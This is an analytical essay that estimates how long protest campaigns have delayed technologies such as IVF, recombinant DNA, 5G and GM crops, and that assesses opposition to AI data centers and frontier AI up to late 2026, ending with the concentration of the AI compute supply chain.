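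Leading powers have sometimes given up a weapon without waiting for their rivals to do the same. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, after a nerve gas accident had turned public opinion against chemical and biological weapons. His advisers thought germ weapons had little military value for a country that already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. This did little harm to the United States, which could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A government would have much more reason to keep a weapon if it believed its rival was secretly gaining a decisive advantage, and none of these campaigns persuaded a leading power to accept that risk alone.

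## Typical delays and the conditions behind them

Few researchers have tried to compare campaigns against different technologies on one scale. Harrison did so in 2023 by estimating how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome that campaigners wanted. The highest of the eleven ranges is 40 to 70 points, for the British climate targets that the Extinction Rebellion protests influenced in 2019. The lowest is 1 to 10 points, for the stricter ozone rules of 1990. The other estimates include 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt on genetically modified crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power, 5 to 25 for the first American bans on CFCs in the late 1970s, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to abandon its nuclear bomb program.

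The ranges Harrison calls confidence intervals are quick judgments that don't come from a sample or a statistical model. Harrison studied only genetically modified crops in depth. Some of the ranges rest largely on timing, such as how soon Harvard's committee suspended its flight after the Saami Council's letter. None of the eleven ranges includes zero, which amounts to ruling out that protest made no difference, or backfired, in any of these cases. A few hours of reading can't justify that much confidence, especially about Sweden.

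The crop estimate is the best supported, and it is enough for a worldwide calculation. Europe's halt on modified crops lasted 5.6 years. If European farmers had switched half their suitable land to modified crops, they would have planted about 11 percent of the world's total in 2004.

worldwide delay = (0.3 to 0.5) × 5.6 years × 0.11 = about 2 to 4 months

This spreads Europe's delay over all the land in the world that would have grown modified crops. Another measure is how much later the world total reached a given size because of Europe's absence. That delay was a little over a year, and 30 to 50 percent of it is four to seven months. Both figures would be lower if farmers elsewhere planted more because Europeans didn't.

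Harrison's choice of cases leaves out most failures and some successes, such as many of the 61 automated decision systems (software for tasks like detecting welfare fraud) that Western governments canceled between 2011 and 2020. The missing failures matter more for a forecast, and three lesser-known campaigns help correct for them.

### In vitro fertilization

In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, spread despite fierce opposition. The British physiologist Robert Edwards and two colleagues reported the first convincing fertilization of human eggs in a laboratory in 1969. Two years later the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical science, refused to fund the next steps, though not because of campaigners. *Robert Edwards*, a biographical article by one of his first graduate students, describes hostility from the press and from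 other scientists and doctors, who saw the work as experimentation on people, thought overpopulation a more pressing problem than infertility, and disliked his talking to reporters. For seven years he and his assistant, Jean Purdy, made 12-hour round trips to work with the gynecologist Patrick Steptoe near Manchester. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in July 1978.

Opposition in the United States was better organized. Virginia approved the country's first IVF clinic only after a year of acrimonious debate, according to Time's *O.K. for U.S. test-tube clinic*. *Use of in vitro fertilization* quotes the IVF pioneer John Biggers, who remembered a public hearing there as "a shouting match" between anti-abortion campaigners and supporters of IVF. The campaigners objected that doctors would destroy some embryos. But the clinic opened in March 1980 with money from an anonymous donor, and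 thousands of women contacted it soon afterward, according to American Heritage's *America's First Test Tube Baby Turns 25*.

The first American IVF baby was born in December 1981, nearly three and a half years after Louise Brown. By then 14 others had been born in England and Australia, according to PBS's *The US' First Test Tube Baby*. Campaigners can't have caused much of the delay in the last 21 months, because the clinic was open and its doctors were still learning the technique, with no success in the first year. Campaigners therefore delayed the birth by at most the 20 months before the clinic opened, and probably by about one year.

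Opponents had more lasting success in blocking public money. Federal rules required an ethics board to approve each IVF research grant, and the government disbanded the board in 1980 before it had approved any. The Guttmacher Institute calls this a de facto moratorium on federal funding, but research continued without federal money. By 2018 more than 8 million people had been born through IVF, according to *Revisiting selected ethical aspects of current clinical in vitro fertilization (IVF) practice*. Federal money might have made the treatment better or cheaper sooner, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

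### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how a left-wing group called Science for the People warned that the lab's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought with Harvard, held hearings, and in July the city council halted all recombinant DNA work in the city.

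Scheffler gives the length of the halt as three months, but *A Controversy On Tape*, a German-language history of the debate, gives it as half a year. The longer figure is probably closer to what scientists experienced, because the citizens' board that the council had appointed to study the risks didn't report until January 1977. (It was also separate from a pause that scientists had imposed on themselves. In July 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on two types of experiment, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.)

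The board recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones, and the council agreed. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the city now prohibited experiments that federal guidelines allowed. Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space at MIT and in New York State while they waited for their own building. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in England.

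The rules ended up attracting companies. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, chose Cambridge in 1980 mainly to be near Harvard and MIT, but also because the political fight there was over and neighboring towns might still object. A second company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, but the aldermen refused it a permit. It opened in Boston instead and moved to Cambridge in 1982. When Biogen applied to expand that year, no citizens came to the hearing to oppose it. Vellucci had also changed his mind, and told the head of the Genetics Institute in private that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company and its taxes. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

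### 5G masts

More than 300 Italian municipalities banned 5G between April and June 2020. The pandemic had set off a rumor that 5G spread Covid-19, but *Municipal 5G bans during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Gerli, 2021) found that the opposition was older than the rumor. In the Marche region, where a quarter of municipalities had bans, environmentalists had campaigned against wireless technology for years, and local politicians coordinated the bans. On July 16 the national government issued a decree that stopped municipalities from excluding masts from whole areas (VareseNews, *Decreto semplificazioni, stop alle ordinanze contro il 5G*, 2020), so most of the bans lasted less than four months. Italy's 5G coverage has since reached 99.8 percent, against an EU average of 96.8 percent (Italy's Department for Digital Transformation, *Digital Decade*, 2026).

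Swiss opponents did somewhat better. In spring 2019, the cantons of Geneva and Vaud stopped issuing permits for 5G antennas (Le News' *Geneva blocks the erection of 5G mobile antennas* (2019)). Geneva's parliament then passed a law meant to block 5G expansion for three years, but a court struck it down in April 2021 (Telecompaper's *Swisscom, Sunrise UPC win legal battle over 5G moratorium in Geneva* (2021)). The judges found too little evidence that the masts were dangerous, and federal law required the phone companies to provide coverage (World Radio Switzerland's *Geneva 5G ban killed by federal court*).

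Individual disputes can last longer than the bans did. The head of Swisscom, the largest Swiss phone company, told Mobile Europe that he expected one legal case over 5G equipment to take five to eight years. Brussels got 5G only in late 2023, more than three years after 30 other Belgian municipalities. RCR Wireless News' *Belgian operators get ready to launch 5G in Brussels* attributes this to the city's strict limits on radiation, which predated 5G. Ordinary politics can also cause long delays. A dispute over how to share the revenue from 5G licenses slowed the rollout across Belgium until November 2021, according to CMS's *5G regulation and law in Belgium*.

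*Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* counts 105 arson attacks on 5G masts in 2020. No group claimed responsibility for most of them, so they don't qualify as an organized campaign. They also had no visible effect on national coverage.

### How long the delays were

The Cambridge and Geneva campaigns might count as great successes on Harrison's scale, because officials imposed the halts that opponents wanted. But the halts were short, so the campaigns caused little delay.

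| Technology | Place | Observed delay | Likely attributable part | Effect on world use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished reactor | Austria | 48 years so far | Possibly most of it | Negligible | Not over |
| Abortion pill | United States | 12 years | 6–9 years | Late in much of Europe too | A seller with nothing else to boycott |
| Supersonic flight over land | United States | 27 years of Concorde service | 3–8 years | Small | Not over; repeal proposed |
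| Supersonic airliner | United States | 48 years since planned service | 1.5–6 years | Similar, as nobody replaced Concorde | Not over |
| Geoengineering flight (SCoPEx) | Sweden | 5.5 years so far | 2–3 years | Companies took over some research | Not over; project closed |
| Nuclear power | Germany | 12 years of operation lost per reactor | 1–4 years | Small | Not over |
| New modified crops | European Union | 5 years 7 months | 1.7–2.8 years | 2–7 months | Labeling rules, then a Commission decision |
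| 5G masts | Geneva | 2 years | Unknown, at most 2 years | None | Court ruling |
| Typical 1970s reactor | United States | About 4 years | 4–18 months | Not measured | Plant opened |
| Contested wind farm | United States | 14 months | Most of it | Negligible | Plant opened |
| IVF | United States | 3 years 5 months | About 1 year, at most 20 months | None measurable | State approval and private money |
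| Recombinant DNA | Cambridge, Mass. | About 6 months | Nearly all | None measurable | Citizens' report |
| 5G masts | Italian towns | Under 4 months | Most of it | None | National decree |
| Nuclear power | France | Little | Close to zero | None | Never halted |

The longest halts continue unless somebody acts to end them. Austria would have to change its law to run the reactor, and the FAA has to write a new rule before airliners can fly supersonically over the United States. Halts ended quickly where a higher authority wanted the technology, as in Italy, or where officials had agreed to review the halt by a set date, as in Cambridge.

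Opponents typically delay a single project that survives by four months to two years, with about one year as a reasonable central guess. This is the firmest of the estimates because it draws on hundreds of energy projects, though developers supplied much of the data.

In a national market, the delay attributable to campaigners ranges from nothing to about nine years. Campaigns that win a national halt typically cause one to four years of delay, but most campaigns don't win one. Austria shows that several decades are possible. How much of a halt campaigners caused is much less certain than how long it lasted, and the true delay attributable to them could easily be half or double these estimates.

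Worldwide, campaigns have usually delayed technologies already in use by somewhere between zero and several months. They may have delayed the development of a few technologies by years, but only where hardly anyone else was ready to do the work, as with supersonic airliners, modified wheat and outdoor geoengineering tests. These worldwide figures are the least reliable, and no study has measured one directly.

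The probabilities need correcting too. The midpoints of Harrison's eleven ranges average about 24 percentage points. If each campaign on the list is matched by one that changed nothing, the average falls to 12. The real ratio of ineffective campaigns to listed ones is unknown, but 12 is close to the 12.5 points by which opposition raised the failure rate in the worked example of 100 wind farms. The match is partly luck, because both figures depend on rough assumptions. Still, 10 to 15 points is a more sensible starting point for an unfamiliar campaign than the 30 to 50 that Harrison gives Europe's crop protesters.

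### Which conditions matter

Nearly all the long delays involved veto points, but a veto point causes a long delay only if the people who hold it keep refusing and nobody above them is willing to intervene. Congress could stop the supersonic transport by refusing to fund it, and five European governments could block new crops. Italian mayors also had a veto point, but they lost it within months because national law overrode it. Massachusetts' highest court later confirmed that towns could restrict hazardous research more tightly than federal law did, but by then Cambridge wanted the companies.

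Campaigners' allies in government explain why India blocked a genetically modified eggplant that Bangladesh approved. They don't explain the outcome in Austria, where voters stopped the reactor in a referendum even though the chancellor wanted it. In Geneva, parties from the Greens to the right-wing Swiss People's Party supported the restrictions, but their support wasn't enough.

Trigger events are less important than their fame suggests. Germany reversed its nuclear policy within days of Fukushima, and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty two years later. But opponents delayed the abortion pill and the supersonic transport without any such event, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. The pandemic helped spread Italy's 5G bans, but the bans delayed the masts by only months. A dramatic event can also help a technology. British medical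 institutions began to drop their opposition to IVF only after Louise Brown was born healthy.

Campaigns can more easily halt a technology that offers its users little. European shoppers gained almost nothing from genetically modified food, whereas IVF gave infertile couples a child. The abortion pill is the main exception, since women who wanted it waited 12 years. A large benefit to society does not make up for a lack of customers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, but Harvard's geoengineering balloon had no customers.

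Available substitutes also make a halt easier to accept. Producers of CFCs could sell other chemicals, and nuclear powers could test underground. But the 5G bans failed quickly even though people could keep using their 4G phones. Having a substitute doesn't make a government give up a newer technology that it wants.

Weak economics helped campaigners against American reactors, threshing machines and supersonic airliners, but high profits don't guarantee that a technology survives. Harrison reports that the 2010 extension of German reactors' working lives was worth about €73 billion in extra profits, and parliament revoked the extension a year later.

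Having few producers makes a technology easier to target. One company controlled the abortion pill, so a threat to its American sales also kept the drug out of Germany. A few companies also dominated modified seeds, but worldwide planting nearly tripled during Europe's halt. The outcomes differed because the pill was a tiny part of its owner's business, while Monsanto had staked its future on modified seeds and had willing customers in other countries. Harrison similarly argues that in geoengineering, universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily.

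Golden Rice and India's eggplant were easier to delay because there was no rival state, so waiting made no country less secure. But Congress gave up the supersonic transport while Britain and France were flying Concorde prototypes, and the superpowers ended atmospheric nuclear tests during the Cold War. Congress was risking prestige and export sales rather than security, and the superpowers kept their weapons. Rivalry also matters less when a country benefits from restraint regardless of what others do. Harrison cites an estimate that the ozone treaty would have brought the United States about $3.5 trillion in benefits, for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country had joined.

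There are too few cases to test eight conditions statistically, and several of the conditions tend to occur together. Trigger events and the number of producers look like the weakest predictors by themselves. The strongest are a refusal that nobody overrules and little harm to users, investors or national security from giving the technology up.

### What the evidence on AI has to show

A campaign could delay frontier AI by years rather than months if most of these statements are true:

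1. Some regulator, court, local authority or legislature can refuse what developers need, and no higher authority will overrule it.
2. Developers can't quickly get the same compute in another place, and their competitors aren't close enough behind to take over.
3. The extra cost or waiting time is large compared with what developers and their investors expect to earn.
4. Users and voters would accept the halt, because they can keep the AI they already have or don't much want the next version.
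5. The governments of the leading countries believe they can wait without falling dangerously behind a rival, or that going ahead would harm them whatever the rival does.

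## What opposition to AI has delayed so far

By late 2026, local campaigns had stopped dozens of American data centers, but no campaign against AI itself had demonstrably delayed a frontier model. The two groups of campaigners mostly have different concerns. People who fight a data center tend to live near it and worry about electricity bills, water and noise. People who want to slow AI worry about surveillance, weapons or machines that nobody can control, so moving a data center to another county wouldn't satisfy them.

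### Three counts of stopped data centers

Local opposition ended two American data center projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The figures come from Heatmap Pro, a service that tracks local disputes over energy and data centers. Losses in 2026 were clearly larger, but the three main trackers disagree about how large.

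The first-quarter figures below come from Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives Heatmap Pro's totals. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports the count by Relae, a climate services company.

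| Tracker | What it counts | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Canceled after sustained local opposition | January–September | Not given | $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Canceled after sustained local opposition | July–September | Not given | About $130 billion |
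| Relae | Stopped because of community opposition | July–September | 16 | $64 billion |

The totals differ partly because Data Center Watch includes projects that opponents only delayed, while the other two count only projects that ended. Subtracting the third quarter from Heatmap Pro's total leaves about $130 billion canceled in the first half of the year, which is compatible with the $198 billion that Data Center Watch lists as blocked or delayed in the same months.

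Heatmap Pro and Relae disagree more seriously, because they cover the same three months with nearly the same definition and one total is twice the other. Part of the reason may be that only about 60 percent of data center projects disclose their planned investment, so a tracker has to omit or estimate the rest. Relae's 16 projects average $4 billion each, so one or two very large campuses on only one of the lists would also account for much of the gap.

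The trackers may also differ on which cancellations they attribute to campaigns. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Developers can have several reasons for withdrawing. Fortune (2026) describes a developer that cancelled a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina and blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings. Researchers could reasonably attribute that cancellation to either the campaign or a planning problem.

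Even the trend during 2026 is uncertain. Relae's count of cancellations in the third quarter was more than double the seven it recorded a year earlier. But Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), which the same company published in June under its former name, reported more than 20 cancellations in the first few months of the year. If the company counted the same way both times, cancellations slowed after the spring. Heatmap Pro's dollar figures suggest the opposite, since half of its total came from the third quarter. Data Center Watch found that the number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, but only to 843 in the second.

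*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total for the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, evidently a slip for billion. Relae's total for nearly three years would then be about the same as Heatmap Pro's for nine months. The companies behind all three trackers sell research or advice, so they have some reason to make opposition look serious.

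### How much capacity the opponents stopped

The largest American technology companies were on course to invest more than $800 billion in data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap News. The $260 billion in cancellations equals nearly a third of that, but the real loss is much smaller because some of the projects would have failed anyway and developers can replace others.

About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 ended in cancellation. Suppose that 30 percent would have failed without it, the rate that wind and solar developers reported for their own applications. Opposition then caused 20 of every 50 cancellations. If developers also replace half of the remaining loss at other sites:

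lost investment = $260 billion × (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 × 0.5 = $52 billion

That is about 6.5 percent of a year's spending. If investment grows by 30 percent a year, the companies make up the difference in about three months. Investment has recently grown faster, so the delay would be shorter.

The result depends heavily on how many projects would have failed anyway, and for data centers that share may be well above 30 percent. Developers often apply in several places before choosing one. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that the projects the state grid operator planned to audit in August would together need 200 gigawatts, more than twice the highest demand the grid had recorded. Nobody could have built most of these projects soon. If 45 percent of contested projects would have failed without opposition, the loss falls to $13 billion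 and the delay to about three weeks.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. The $260 billion covers only nine months and leaves out projects that never disclosed a price, some that state moratoriums have stalled, and those that developers never applied to build because they saw the hostility. On the other hand, developers would have spent the money over several years, and the $800 billion includes spending on chips and on sites abroad. An estimate of a few weeks to a few months seems reasonable for the delay to American data center capacity as a whole. The delay to a particular AI model could be longer or shorter, depending on which company lost the site and what else it had available.

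Estimates in gigawatts also suggest a modest effect. The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need by 2035, and about 3 percent of the 167 gigawatts that S&P Global forecasts for 2030 in *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026).

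Shortages of power and equipment probably cause more delay than protesters do. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a February 2026 forecast by Sightline Climate, an energy data firm, that 30 to 50 percent of the data centers due that year would be late. Developers had planned to finish 140, with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts, so the late projects would total roughly five to eight gigawatts if they were of average size. The firm listed community opposition among the causes, with limited power and scarce grid equipment. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

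The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of the year's data centers would be late. It agrees that some projects have been delayed or canceled, but it tracked sites itself and found many on schedule, including enough for the cloud company CoreWeave to reach its target of 1.7 gigawatts by the end of the year. Neither firm separates opposition from other causes of delay, so their disagreement doesn't change the estimate of what campaigns achieved.

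A shortage of electricity could make a campaign either more or less effective. A project that was going to wait two years for a grid connection loses no time to a six-month fight over zoning. But if opponents block a site that already has a connection, the developer may not find another such site quickly, so the campaign can delay the project.

### From zoning boards to statehouses

Most of these cancellations depended on local power to block projects, as with wind and solar farms. In 2026 the campaigns also reached state governments. Legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of the year, and moratorium proposals appeared in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch.

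In April, Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. It would have stopped new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay. Legislators failed to override the veto, so the bill did not directly delay any data centers.

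New York's legislature also passed a one-year moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul decided to act without it (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). On July 14 she signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centers, the largest kind. According to the governor's press release (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*), the pause gives the state time to write rules that protect the environment and other electricity customers. It can last up to a year, until July 2027, unless the state extends it.

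Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion, a little over 1 percent of what the largest technology companies were investing that year. Some of that development can move to other states. The order resembles the halt on DNA research in Cambridge, which ended once officials had written the rules, so the delay will most likely be short. Campaigners deserve much of the credit for the order, since Governor Hochul acted only after legislators had passed their own moratorium.

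Texas is the more important case because so many developers want to build there. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the grid operator, ERCOT, not to approve new data center connections until it had audited the projects waiting to connect. Abbott had also told environmental regulators to stop approving permits (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

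The order probably caused much less delay than that. More than 1,800 projects, 90 percent of them data centers, had overwhelmed ERCOT's approval system, and ERCOT had already begun to study them in batches. Officials told state regulators they had planned most of the same checks for the 250 to 300 projects in the first batch. Abbott's order mainly moved the checks to the start of the process and added a few requirements. Public anger influenced the timing, but ERCOT would have had to sort out the projects anyway.

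Environmental regulators resumed their reviews in mid-November, about three and a half months after the order. ERCOT has also finished its audit, according to *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News. By then Abbott had lost his reelection bid. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January 2027, so developers may face a second halt, this one unrelated to the audit, which ERCOT was planning anyway.

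On November 3, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and, in Maine, three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, including four to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Only Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a restriction. Three more local measures, two in Arkansas and one in North Dakota, were due for a vote in December.

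These results overstate the effect on construction. Nine of the 40 measures weren't binding, and most places that vote on data centers are ones where people already dislike them. Many local halts also cover land that nobody has asked to build on. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several, including a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. Such a moratorium delays nothing until a developer wants the site, though it may keep developers from looking there.

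A halt matters more in an established center of the industry. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline that appeared with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Developers can build in other counties, but few have as many fiber-optic cables and existing data centers to connect to.

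A national moratorium would prevent developers from moving to another state. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, and some of the Democrats about to take leading positions in the House did the same in November 2026. No such law exists, and President Trump could veto one. Federal officials have done less to overrule local restrictions than the Italian government did with 5G masts. In a December 2025 order, Trump called for a federal law to override many state rules on AI, but he exempted most state rules on data centers.

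### Facial recognition: bans that cities took back

Campaigners against AI itself won their clearest early victories over facial recognition software. San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using it in May 2019, after civil liberties groups warned about surveillance and higher error rates for people with dark skin. More than a dozen other American cities followed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software.

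Some bans on police use of facial recognition were short. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020 and let police use the technology again for violent crimes in July 2022, a delay of 19 months. In July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without specific permission from the legislature, and a new law gave them that permission exactly a year later. Rising violent crime had made the bans harder for politicians to defend.

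The bans that survived didn't always stop the searches. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. In New Orleans a private camera network sent live matches to officers' phones for about two years, despite the limits the city had kept when it lifted its ban. This is displacement within a single metropolitan area, which is easy because a photograph takes seconds to send.

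Other companies also replaced the ones that left. Clearview AI, a start-up that matches faces against billions of photos from the internet, said its police customers grew from about 600 agencies in early 2020 to more than 3,100 in 2021. Campaigners delayed official police use of facial recognition in some cities by one to several years, but there is little sign that they slowed its spread across the country.

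### Google and Project Maven

Employees can refuse to build a technology even when no government restricts it. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter against the work in spring 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

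The employees were in a strong position because Google needed scarce engineers much more than it needed a small military contract. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, which women who wanted the abortion pill could not do. Palantir, a data analysis company with close military ties, took over much of the software, and by early 2024 American forces were using Maven to help choose targets for airstrikes.

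Google kept its promise about weapons until February 2025, when it removed the promise from its principles. The protest therefore kept one leading AI company largely out of weapons work for more than six years. The protest's effect on Maven itself is hard to detect. The Pentagon may have lost a few months changing suppliers, but nobody has shown that the program reached soldiers later than it would have with Google's help.

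### Letters, marches and bills against frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer agreed to pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

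The letter caused no delay that anyone has been able to measure. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but OpenAI had finished GPT-4 only months earlier and had reasons unrelated to the letter to wait before a much larger training run. The letter did make a pause a normal subject for newspapers and politicians, which could matter later in the way Giugni's indirect-effect model describes.

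The marches of 2026 have been small. A few hundred people walked past the London offices of several AI companies in February, and a smaller group marched between companies in San Francisco in March, asking each company's leader to promise to pause if the others did. In October, people protested near New York's City Hall against both AI and data centers before a council hearing. No company has said it stopped training a model because of these protests. Even the far larger nuclear freeze marches didn't stop Congress from paying for new missiles.

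Campaigners came closer to a binding law in California. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and could have been sued if the models caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

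The veto prevented new safety duties, but the bill probably wouldn't have caused much delay. It didn't ban any model, and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as compatible with rapid progress. A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers have kept releasing new models since then, so any delay from the law is too small to see from outside.

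In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw AI that is superintelligent or shows warning signs listed in the bill, and pause advanced AI development. Unlike California's laws, it would directly delay development, but it hasn't passed. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

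Campaigners have had more success against data centers than against AI models because data centers need permits. Opponents can stop one by persuading a single local board to refuse the permit. In most places a company needs no permit to train a model, so opponents have to pass a new law, which one governor can block by refusing to sign, as happened with SB 1047. Veto points like these help campaigners only when a technology needs approval, because otherwise they make it harder to pass restrictions.

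### Opinion, allies and users in late 2026

Public opinion now favors opponents of data centers. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports a poll in which the majority against a local data center was large enough to influence most town boards. Americans are also wary of AI in general. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed.

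But the two majorities differ in how useful they are to a campaign. A family that expects a higher electricity bill has a reason to attend a meeting, whereas someone with general worries about AI may never act on them. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction as the November voters' concerns. Residents in other disputes mention water, noise, farmland and air pollution.

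Opponents of data centers have found allies in both parties. Hochul is a Democrat and Abbott a Republican, and both had to face voters in November. Giugni's theory predicts that campaigns get results in such conditions, and the halts in New York and Texas fit it well. The alliance may not last, though. Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that data centers decide elections, so politicians may lose interest if utility bills stop rising. President Trump has dismissed the opposition as Chinese public relations, but experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that this was an exaggeration.

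Campaigners against frontier AI have allies too, but few of them have the power to stop anything. Sanders and Casar can introduce a bill, but they can't halt permits with a signature, as Hochul could. Allies in California's legislature had enough votes to pass SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it.

No single trigger event explains the growth of opposition to data centers. Cancellations rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, as companies proposed more and larger sites and people in one county heard what had happened in another. This supports the earlier conclusion that trigger events alone are a weak predictor. Facial recognition is a partial exception. The killing of George Floyd pushed IBM and Amazon to act within weeks, but cities had begun adopting bans a year earlier.

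A halt on AI products themselves is much less likely because so many people use them. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so a campaign to switch it off would face far more resistance than the European campaign against genetically modified soy did. A halt on new data centers would affect those users less, at least at first, because they would keep the models they already have. They might object later if prices rose or the companies had to ration use.

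Because most complaints are practical, developers can also end many disputes without building less. They can pay for new power lines themselves, choose cooling systems that reuse water, and build farther from houses. But some remedies create new objections. TechSpot notes that a developer who avoids straining the grid by building a gas-fired power plant may anger neighbors worried about air quality, and critics of water use argue that even efficient cooling can strain local supplies at a large enough site.

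## Does concentrated computing power make AI easier to delay?

Blocking data centers delays AI models only if developers can't get the same compute elsewhere. Replacing that compute seems hard, because a handful of companies control each step from raw silicon to a finished model.

### A short supply chain

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. A single foundry in Taiwan, owned by TSMC, makes the chips that supply almost all the computing power behind notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI (2026). The research group Epoch AI attributes the large majority of AI computing power to chips designed by five companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

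Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The data centers are large and easy to find, and 86 sites hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of compute.

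There are also few frontier developers. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five American laboratories used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s in December 2025. OpenAI used 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

Each step has somebody who could refuse, but local campaigners can reach only some of them.

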